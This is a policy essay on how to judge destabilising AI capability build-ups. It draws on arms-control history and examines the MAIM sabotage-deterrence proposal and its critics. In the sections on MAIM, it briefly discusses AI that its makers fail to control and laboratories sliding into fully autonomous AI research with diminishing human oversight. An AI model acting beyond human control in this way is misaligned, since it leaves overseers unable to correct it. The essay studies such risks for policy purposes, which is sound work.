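# Restraint in frontier AI development: how to judge a destabilising build-up, and what developers and states have promised

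## What an AI capability build-up is and how it can threaten a rival

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mainly in the United States and China. A capability build-up is a rapid, deliberate increase in what an actor's AI can do, or in how much of it the actor can run. A rival may interpret such a build-up as preparation to coerce or attack, and may respond by speeding up its own AI development, resorting to sabotage or going to war.

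The builder is usually a company, but a foreign government can still feel threatened. When Google's DeepMind produced AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, as Patell and Guest recount in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). The link between company and state has since become more concrete. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Developers also link AI to state power. *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, states that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations.

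### Chips, models and know-how

An actor can build up its chips, its models or its know-how, and the three look quite different from outside.

Compute is the stock of chips and data centres that train and run AI, though the word can also mean the number of operations they perform. The hardware is bulky, and an inspector can count it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and the data centres that house them.

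A trained model is a file of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, so copying a model is far easier than making one. A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's outputs. In Aarne and Petrie's analysis of how a state might cheat on rules built into AI chips, training a forbidden model would take a large number of compromised chips, adjusting or misusing an existing model would take a few, and smuggling a model out might take a single device.

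Know-how is the hardest of the three to see. It consists of training methods, code and the judgement of experienced researchers, and it can improve sharply without any change visible from outside. Someone planning to cripple a rival's programme would consider all three as targets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists the possible targets as chip foundries, data centres and their power supply, the models themselves, and the people, from researchers to investors.

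### The security dilemma

A build-up can alarm other states even if the builder has no wish to attack anyone. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the best-known analysis of the problem. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have fewer harmless options. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it put German trade at risk whatever Britain intended. Good intentions don't remove the threat, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

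Jervis argues that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

The offence–defence balance raises questions of money and timing. The money question is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If fifty cents is enough, the state can answer an extra $100 million from its rival with $50 million, the rival can answer that with $25 million, and the exchange dies out. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, each round is bigger than the last. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a reason to build more.

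The timing question is whether, given the existing forces, a state does better by striking first or by waiting. Crisis stability, which Jervis calls short-run stability, exists when nobody gains by striking first. The two kinds of stability often occur together but need not. A state that spreads its AI over many hardened sites gives its rival less reason to strike first, but the rival may see only the extra compute in the duplicate data centres and order more of its own.

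Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what one has. | The dilemma exists but is milder. A state can gain safety while costing others only a little of theirs. |
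| Offensive and defensive postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

Jervis thought most periods of history come closest to the top right, since attacking a fortified position is usually harder than holding it. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left because its generals and ministers misjudged their weapons. Trenches and machine guns had given defence the advantage, but these leaders believed attack had it, so they rushed to mobilise before the other side could. Jervis argued that if they had understood their weapons correctly, they would have been living in the doubly stable world.

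Fairly good evidence places frontier AI in the top row. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, put it in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and run through the whole economy. An algorithm that schedules deliveries, for example, can also coordinate drones. They argue that an inspector who could tell the uses apart would also learn military and industrial secrets. They think policy could make the uses easier to distinguish, for instance by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, but neither is general practice today.

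The column is much less certain. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects AI to lower the barriers to cyberwarfare and biological weapons dramatically, which would favour attackers. James Fearon replies that AI good enough to transform cyberattack should also be good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and that the net effect between equally equipped rivals is unclear. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, argues that even a very intelligent planner would suffer heavy losses getting through well-prepared defences on land. AI therefore belongs provisionally in the top row, somewhere between the dangerous world and the milder one. A government that cannot tell which of the two it is in may well prepare for the worse, as governments did in 1914.

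### Provocative, destabilising, escalatory

Commentators use "provocative", "destabilising" and "escalatory" almost interchangeably, but the words describe different faults. A build-up is provocative if a rival is likely to read it as a hostile threat, whatever the builder intends. It is destabilising if it gives some party a stronger reason to race, strike first or strike preventively. It is escalatory if it raises the level or widens the scope of a confrontation already under way. Most alarming moves fit more than one of these descriptions, so examples that fit only one have to be hypothetical.

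Suppose a state at peace stages a public exercise in which its AI plans a blockade of a neighbour's ports. The neighbour has known about the model for a year and has an equally good one. The exercise is provocative, but it does not change anyone's present or expected strength, so it adds no reason to build or to strike. There is also no existing confrontation for it to escalate.

A move can be destabilising without being provocative or escalatory. Suppose a state relocates all its frontier chips and the only copies of its best models to one lightly guarded site because electricity is cheap there. Its rival sees thrift or carelessness, not a threat. But a single strike could now destroy the whole programme, and that will tempt the rival to strike first in a later crisis.

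An escalatory move can pose little threat to a rival. If two states are fighting over steel tariffs and one extends the tariffs to chatbot subscriptions, the dispute escalates because it now covers another class of goods. But the other state has good chatbots of its own and sees the step as ordinary bargaining, so it has no new reason to race or attack.

### Why an expected shift in power can bring an attack now

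A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. War destroys things that both sides value, so some bargain should always leave both better off than fighting. Many explanations of why states miss that bargain appeal to ignorance or bluff. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining can fail even when each side knows everything about the other, because the rising state cannot commit to keeping the bargain once it is stronger.

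The argument runs as follows. Two states share something worth 1 in every period, and war would permanently destroy a fraction *d* of it. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and from the next period onwards with probability *p* + Δ. Once that shift has happened, the rising state will accept no less than (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) per period, since it could expect that much from fighting. The declining state can therefore hope for everything today, at the very best, and 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) in each later period. By fighting at once it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) in every period. If both states care enough about the future, the one good period hardly counts, and the declining state prefers war whenever

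Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a fifth of the value of what is in dispute, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to make the declining state prefer war now. The rising state would willingly promise not to exploit its greater power later, but the promise would not be credible because it would then have a strong reason to break it. Better information does not solve this problem. On Powell's reading, Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims.

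A first-strike advantage works like other sudden shifts in power, because a state that waits gives its opponent the chance to attack first. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*, and being attacked first lowers it by *f*, no settlement satisfies both sides once 2*f*(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*, where *d* is the share of the disputed good that fighting would destroy.

The formula also shows why nuclear weapons matter so much to the argument about AI. If war destroys half of what is at stake, Δ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues. To overturn nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed without a realistic test beforehand, and a state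 that feared a missile shield could smuggle warheads in or hide them at sea.

That is a strong argument against all-out war between nuclear powers, but a much weaker one against lesser acts. Mueller points out that a state could also use cyberattack, sabotage or assassination, sometimes without anyone proving who did it. Powell modelled a fight to the finish, so his formula fits covert action only loosely. Still, the less a state stands to lose by attacking, the smaller the expected shift in power that makes an attack worthwhile. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, relies on the saboteur having little to lose.

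Rivals expect a large Δ because of recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. With most technologies, a follower can copy the leader and narrow the gap. But Patell and Guest note that if the leader's AI does the research, a small initial lead may compound into a large one. At the extreme, some writers foresee a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but they add that adversaries who believe in it may still be tempted to attack.

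The danger also depends on whether a rival can see the shift coming. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observed that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not ordinary economic growth. In their model, peace holds when that investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. When a state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish before its rival can respond, and a fearful rival may strike without conclusive evidence. Data centres are close to the visible case, but self-improving AI could make much of its progress in know-how and model weights, inside existing buildings, which brings it worryingly close to the hidden case.

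*Hedging for Better Bets* is more hopeful. In its model, the declining state applies limited pressure short of war. This makes faking friendliness less rewarding, so friendly behaviour becomes believable, and preventive war makes sense only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals clash. But such signals need time to build up, and a fast enough research cycle might not leave much time. Fearon replies that the physical world would slow things down anyway, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, supply chains and trained troops.

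If the problem is that a state cannot bind its future self, its promises need something to support them. A restraint commitment is a promise to limit what a party builds, how fast it builds it, or how it uses it. One form is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Others may believe the promise if there is verification, meaning they can check from outside that the party keeps it. In AI companies, some of this checking is done by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Others may also believe the promise if it involves a costly signal, an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would lose too much by taking it.

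### Who leads in late 2026

American companies lead as of early December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, while the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. That rough estimate covers only released models, and the leading laboratories hold stronger ones back. A lead of months is close to the rough parity that Vaynman and Volpe expected in 2025, though they also expected breakthroughs to be fairly public, an assumption that looks less safe now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, limited only by money and physical supply. RAND (2026) counts five related races between nations, including the races to develop human-level general AI, to turn AI into military power and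 to adopt it across the economy. A country could trail in developing general AI and still win the race to adopt AI, and Mueller thinks Beijing might choose that course, letting American firms go first and following quickly.

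## How arms control has judged whether a build-up is destabilising

Governments have judged build-ups in four main ways. Arms-exporting states have worked through lists of questions, the United States has required written reviews of its own weapons programmes, the Reagan administration set conditions for missile defence, and treaties have put ceilings on ships and tanks. Most of these methods rely on an official's judgement, but negotiators agree a ceiling in advance, so inspectors only have to count.

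### Questions for arms exporters

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the group's *Initial Elements* (1996), members adopted the aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms. In 1998 they agreed on a list of questions to help officials recognise such accumulations. The group's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reproduces the list, with amendments from 2004 and 2011.

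The first questions on the list are whether the state wants the weapons for self-defence or for prestige, strategic advantage or the chance to copy the design, and whether the quantities fit its likely needs. Officials then compare the forces in the region, including their training, morale and whether their deployment suits attack or defence. Later questions concern the state's record on treaties, the openness of its military accounts, and whether it has the trained people to operate the weapons.

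Several of the questions officials ask about a build-up correspond to the distinction between provocative, destabilising and escalatory moves. On provocation, they ask whether neighbours would see the weapons as a direct threat, and whether the real balance of forces justifies that fear. On destabilisation, they ask whether potential adversaries would feel they had to risk using force first in a crisis, and whether other states would want similar or offsetting weapons. On escalation, they ask whether the build-up would make an existing conflict worse.

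The list identifies weapons that extend a state's reach, have few or no countermeasures, or help to inflict strategic harm. Its drafters added that a purchase that is harmless alone may be destabilising when combined with other equipment. For example, a battery of air-defence missiles could be destabilising if it will shield a rocket force within range of a neighbour's capital.

The weakness of these questions is that they come with no rule for deciding whether a build-up is destabilising. Members agreed that the list is non-binding and incomplete and has no fixed order of priority, so two governments can apply it honestly and disagree. Each government also makes its own licensing decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the list has ever led to a refusal. The questions cover weapons that a state builds at home, but an exporter can withhold only what it sells. The Wassenaar Arrangement's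 *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996* lists both Russia and Ukraine as members, and membership did not protect Ukraine from Russia's largely home-built arsenal. China, a major arms producer, is not a member.

### Reviewing one's own weapons

In 1975 the US Congress required the executive branch to assess how its military programmes would affect arms control. Legislators doubted that it was fully considering arms control when it planned weapons, according to an audit, *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977). Every budget request for a nuclear weapons programme had to include "a complete statement" of the effects on arms control policy and negotiations. So did requests for any other military programme that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year. The National Security Council, which coordinates security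 policy for the president, could add cheaper programmes on the advice of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Officials looked favourably on a programme if it made forces less vulnerable, strengthened deterrence, allowed easy verification and did not encourage an arms race. Analysts at the arms control agency had more detailed questions, such as whether the weapon would improve warning of an attack or raise the threshold for nuclear use. But the agency never formally adopted these guidelines, and the departments agreed on only three broad criteria: the effect on international negotiations, consistency with the administration's own policy, and compliance with existing agreements. A weapon could meet all three and still give an adversary a strong reason to strike first.

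In the first year at least 70 programmes seemed to qualify, but Congress received only 16 statements. Most were a single paragraph that focused on the programme's benefits, and they arrived after Congress had authorised the defence budget. In the second year Congress received 26 statements and a list of 76 other programmes that supposedly had no obvious effect on arms control. The Congressional Research Service thought roughly half of those 76 also needed statements.

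Incentives explain much of this. In the first year the Defense Department drafted the statements on its own weapons, and one official there complained that Congress had asked the department to shoot itself in the foot. The arms control agency relied on the department for information, so it avoided a fight. Even so, one of its officials thought its access had worsened. Defense staff who had once answered questions by telephone now wanted meetings, and they sometimes let the agency's analysts read documents only if they took no notes. The agency spent 6,400 staff-hours on the second round, much of that time defending its reading of the law. A more independent author might not have fixed the statements, though. Staats compared ten of the agency's internal analyses with the versions Congress received and found that the internal ones contained more information but not much more analysis.

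The cost threshold was also a bad guide to danger, because it covered routine purchases of ammunition but missed cheap weapons, including some chemical and biological ones, that could do far more harm to stability. Agencies also disagreed about whether the law applied to civilian technology. It covered "weapons systems or technology", which the Defense Department took to mean weapons technology only. The arms control agency thought it could also include civilian research, which would have brought in laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. The National Security Council opposed including civilian work. In 1978 the U.S. Congress changed the wording to "technology with potential military application".

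Even with the broader wording, the process was a conspicuous failure that hardly ever changed an outcome, according to Koplow's *Un-Repeal*. The paper contrasts it with the environmental impact statements on which it was modelled, which spread through American government and around the world. Part of the reason may be that courts could not enforce the process. Before the law passed, an objection now in the Ford Library predicted that private citizens would use the new statements to challenge defence policy in court, as they had under environmental law. Congress prevented this by barring courts from compelling anyone to comply, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. In 1994, Congress abolished the duty to assess programmes. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still requires that the Secretary of State be kept informed about them.

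### A cost test for missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet officials argued that it would force them to build more missiles, according to an American diplomat's memo reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, responded to such worries by saying that a defence would have to be effective, survivable and cost-effective at the margin, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The last condition meant that new missiles had to cost the Soviet Union more than the matching defences cost the United States.

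Three months later Reagan made survivability and cost-effectiveness official requirements in a directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Survivability corresponds to Jervis's question about timing, because if a few shots could disable a defence, an enemy would be tempted to fire them early in a crisis. *Time* reported Nitze's warning that such defences would be "tempting targets". Cost-effectiveness corresponds to Jervis's question about money, and was meant to keep the Soviet Union from building enough missiles to overwhelm the defence.

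Some invented figures show how the cost test works. Suppose that each extra Soviet warhead costs $20 million and that the United States has to spend $15 million on interceptors to stop it. If the Soviet Union spends $2 billion on 100 more warheads, the United States can stop them for $1.5 billion. The defence passes the test, and the Soviet Union has little reason to build the extra warheads.

Now suppose that each warhead travels with ten decoys costing $1 million apiece, and that the defence can't tell them from the real thing. Each package costs Moscow $30 million. The United States has to shoot at 11 objects, which costs $165 million, so the same defence fails badly. Better sensors could reverse the answer again. If they screened out 95 percent of the decoys, the United States would have to shoot at an average of 1.5 objects per warhead, at a cost of $22.5 million against Moscow's $30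 million. In general, the defence passes if

*c*(1 + *m*) < *w* + *nd*,

where *c* is the cost of shooting at one object, *m* is the number of decoys per warhead that the sensors fail to screen out, *w* is the price of a warhead, *n* is the number of decoys that travel with it and *d* is the price of a decoy. The cost of setting up the defence does not appear in the formula. A shield could cost hundreds of billions of dollars to establish and still pass, because the test concerns only what happens when the rival adds one more missile.

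Applying Nitze's cost condition requires reliable cost estimates, and in the 1980s these differed widely. One Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called that an extreme estimate and argued that the cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. Neither side could prove its case, and the Soviet figure compared total costs, whereas Nitze's condition compared the cost of one more interceptor with that of one more missile. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, found major uncertainties about the cost, effectiveness and survivability of the systems under study, so nobody could apply any of Nitze's conditions with much confidence.

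A defence could also meet the conditions and still frighten the other side. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that side had left after a first strike. Reagan made this complaint about Soviet defences in the directive, noting that they would work best against American forces that a Soviet strike had already weakened. Yet he described American defences as ones that "threaten no one", and neither of his two requirements tested that claim. The administration also kept the final judgement for itself, promising to consult Moscow before deploying anything but ruling out a Soviet veto.

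### Ceilings on ships and tanks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, that five naval powers could have. Britain and the United States accepted limits of 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. The negotiators based these figures largely on the fleets that already existed, not on a theory of stability. Japan took the smaller share partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

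The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) defined the danger more clearly. NATO and the Warsaw Pact wanted to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive, so they limited the equipment that such an attack would need. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single country could hold more than about a third of the combined total. The negotiators also had to define a tank, and settled on an armoured fighting vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. Members exchanged lists of what they held and let inspectors check them.

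States soon exploited the gaps in these rules. The naval powers had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but had not limited the number of cruisers, so they competed by building cruisers up to that limit. Before signing the CFE treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings would not apply. It also claimed that three of its army divisions now belonged to the navy's coastal defences and so did not count towards the ceilings.

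Arms ceilings last only as long as the parties to a treaty want them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023.

### Conditions that the tests share

All of these tests depend on having something to count, a known purpose for it, a named reviewer and enough time to respond.

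| Test | What officials count | Purpose they assume | Who decides | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | Weapons, troops and military spending | Inferred from doctrine and foreign policy | Each exporting government | Until the exporter grants a licence |
| Impact statements | Programmes in the budget | Military | The executive branch, which reports to Congress | Until the budget vote |
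| Nitze criteria | The price of one more warhead and of stopping it | Stopping ballistic missiles | The US president | Years of research before deployment |
| Naval treaty | Tonnage and gun size | Battle between fleets | The five signatories | The years it takes to build a battleship |
| CFE treaty | Five types of equipment | Surprise attack or a large offensive | The signatories, with inspectors | The time it takes to assemble an invasion force |

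A battleship met these conditions unusually well. It took about three years to build, usually in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so a rival that noticed an illegal ship could start its own before the first one sailed. It also had no civilian use. Few AI models have all of these features.

The tests worked less well when a condition they depended on was missing. Questions of purpose caused problems for the impact statements as soon as civilian research came up, and the first set arrived too late to affect the budget. The Nitze criteria required cost figures that nobody had. Who carried out the review mattered just as much, because a department that reviews its own programme has a strong reason to approve it.

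### Whether any test stopped a programme

The ceilings in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 clearly limited shipbuilding, and they restrained rivals at the same time. The United States abandoned six unfinished battleships of the South Dakota class and four battlecruisers, and converted two more battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers ordered in 1921. Money was short after the First World War, so some of these ships might never have sailed anyway, but any government would have found it hard to stop alone while the others kept building.

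The naval treaty held back battleship building for most of 14 years, which was the purpose of its ceilings, but it did not prevent war in the Pacific. Critics instead judge it by what came later. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper opposing a ban on nuclear tests, puts it among policies that failed or made matters worse by weakening American resolve and emboldening adversaries.

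It is harder to tell how much the CFE treaty achieved. By late 1995 its members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and the Soviet Union broke up later that year, so the Soviet successor states would probably have retired much of this equipment anyway. The treaty's main contribution may have been to let all its members observe the cuts.

The neutron bomb is the best candidate for a case in which an arms control impact statement changed a decision. It was a small hydrogen warhead for artillery and short-range rockets, designed to kill mainly by radiation. In July 1977, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Weapon ‘threat to S.A.L.T.’*, the arms control agency warned the White House that producing it could jeopardise arms talks with the Soviet Union. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television episode *Neutron Bomb*, Senator John Heinz cited the impact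 statement requirement as a safeguard against hasty decisions. President Carter deferred production in April 1978. The uproar over the bomb in America, Europe and the Soviet Union, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* recounts, is a likelier cause than any impact statement. Carter did not cancel the programme, and Reagan later had the weapons built and put into storage.

Some legislators wanted to strengthen the statements by making funding depend on them. Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 984* describes a House bill for the 1979 budget that would have barred spending on a nuclear warhead for one naval missile until Congress had an impact statement for it. Such a rule could have delayed a weapon, but officials could still have satisfied it with another paragraph of little substance.

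People who knew Nitze disagreed about whether he meant to stop SDI. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had led a lobby group for missile defence, said the criteria were meant to kill the programme. William Burns, a general who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they were meant to kill only an early and imprudent deployment, according to *The Strategic Concept*. The United States never deployed the shield Reagan had in mind. That is consistent with either account, but technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War could also explain it.

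The United States later built a more limited defence. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how George W. Bush left the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences amid worries about states such as North Korea. A rich country facing only a few missiles can afford to spend far more on each interceptor than its opponent spends on each warhead. The United States could therefore consider a defence worth buying even if it failed Nitze's cost test, but Russia and China would have to judge for themselves whether it would stay limited.

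## The case for deterring bids for dominance by threat of sabotage

An arms control test can show that a build-up is destabilising without giving anyone a way to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that with AI, the builder's rivals would stop it themselves. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The paper argues that no great power would let another be alone in reaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would sabotage the attempt, and because everyone would expect that, nobody would try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

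### From a bid for dominance to a standoff

The argument starts with a state that seeks a "strategic monopoly", which is much the same as a decisive strategic advantage. If the state keeps control of its superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI itself may threaten everyone. Rivals therefore fear for their survival in both cases, and the builder's assurances won't help much because of Powell's commitment problem. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

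Rivals care about how far their AI is behind the leader's, not how good the leader's AI is. A lead of a few months is tolerable while progress is slow, but not once recursive self-improvement begins to widen it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. At that speed, a rival three months behind could be years behind in ability.

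The case also depends on rivals being able to disable such a project. Frontier AI relies on enormous data centres, chips from a fragile supply chain and companies with weak security. A hostile state could begin with espionage, escalate to covert interference and then open cyberattacks, and keep physical strikes as a last resort. A government that expects to lose its project this way has good reason not to start it, or to proceed at a pace its rivals will tolerate.

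The logic applies to whichever country is ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument, asks readers to imagine China in the lead and the United States deciding how to respond. The article denies advocating attacks. The hope is that the standoff will buy time, and that states might later agree to let AI research automate itself slowly, under joint supervision and with a deal to share the benefits.

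### Which projects would justify sabotage

This view leads to a test that rules out much less than a ban on advanced AI would. Hendrycks and colleagues separate "destabilizing AI projects" from acceptable use, and they don't want anyone to attack data centres that only run consumer services. Under this test, a reviewer would ask whether a successful project would leave rivals defenceless or produce an AI that its makers might fail to control.

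The clearest warning sign is what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an "intelligence recursion", a form of recursive self-improvement in which AI does the research with full autonomy. They distinguish it from research in which AI only assists, and describe a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation by themselves. Disrupting such an effort, they say, would clearly be warranted. They reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a threshold because the term has too little meaning for a rival to know what to avoid.

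A reviewer would also ask whether rivals can still see the project and reach it. If a state hardens its data centres while refusing inspection and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirmation of hostile intent. This seems to conflict with Jervis's idea of crisis stability, which hardening should improve. Timing partly explains the difference, because hardening may remove the temptation to attack once it is complete, but until then it gives rivals a reason to attack before the work is finished.

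Under this test, a company could double the number of chips that serve its chatbot without causing alarm, but the same chips would be a legitimate target if they ran thousands of AI researchers with no human in charge. The two uses might look identical from outside, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections. AI systems would examine a site's code and commands and report only whether it complied, which would protect trade and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is speculative, but argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand such access.

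They also want rivals to agree on an escalation ladder, a shared understanding of the steps from espionage up to physical attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would spare lives if a strike came, but it might also make leaders more willing to order one.

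### Where the line would fall

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised the proposal in a 2025 essay. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argued for mutual restraint and resilience instead. One objection is that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Wildeford and Delaney, writing as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a leader in AI could exploit this by advancing in small steps, none of them big enough to justify a strike.

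Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous research is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival seems keen to find out. Where words fail, small early acts of sabotage could show the builder that it has gone too far. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds a similar example. NATO has no bright line for shooting down a Russian jet or drone, yet the uncertainty still restrains Russia. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

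That is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold. A weaker form of the objection survives, though, because neither side may be able to tell when a builder has crossed even a blurred one. Everybody notices a blackout, and radar can pick up a jet in the wrong airspace. But a laboratory can drift into autonomous research as people check fewer and fewer of the AI's decisions, perhaps without any single event that a rival could see.

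David Abecassis, another critic, argued that the research cycle might finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it were faster, states could set earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But earlier red lines would cover more ordinary research, and the leader would have more to lose by accepting them.

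### What a rival could know and hit

The RAND critics also doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger. Until then, they say, most laboratories are so badly secured that a well-resourced state can find out a great deal.

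They are probably right about the source of the danger, but the objection still stands. A government with poor information can wait, but one that has publicly threatened to sabotage dangerous projects may feel it has to act on whatever information it has to protect its reputation. Inspections would help only if the suspected state let the inspectors in.

Relying on weak security is also awkward. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving rival governments able to look in and interfere. Delaney accepts this, writing that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to adopt the very highest level of cybersecurity. It would be hard to persuade a company to accept that policy when its most valuable asset is a file that a spy could copy.

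Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state would not need to attack on that scale. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

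The two sides have different tasks in mind. Crippling a country's entire AI industry would require reaching a great many sites, while delaying one frontier project might require reaching only a few, perhaps without firing a weapon. The objection is therefore weak against a plan to win a delay, but strong against one to keep a determined country from ever building superintelligence. That country could rebuild, spread its training over more sites and start again from saved copies of its models. A saboteur would have to keep attacking, and the victim would learn something about defence from each attack.

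### A standoff that rewards moving first

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would create what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. He thinks the comparison with the Cold War gets the history backwards, because MAIM is a policy of striking first, while nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless.

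Wildeford and Delaney make the comparison in more detail. They list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work:

- a clear red line
- visible attacks
- attackers that the victim could identify
- forces that would survive a first strike
- retaliation that would almost certainly succeed
- weapons that stayed under control
- a shared understanding of all this

They judge that AI sabotage lacks four of these (the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

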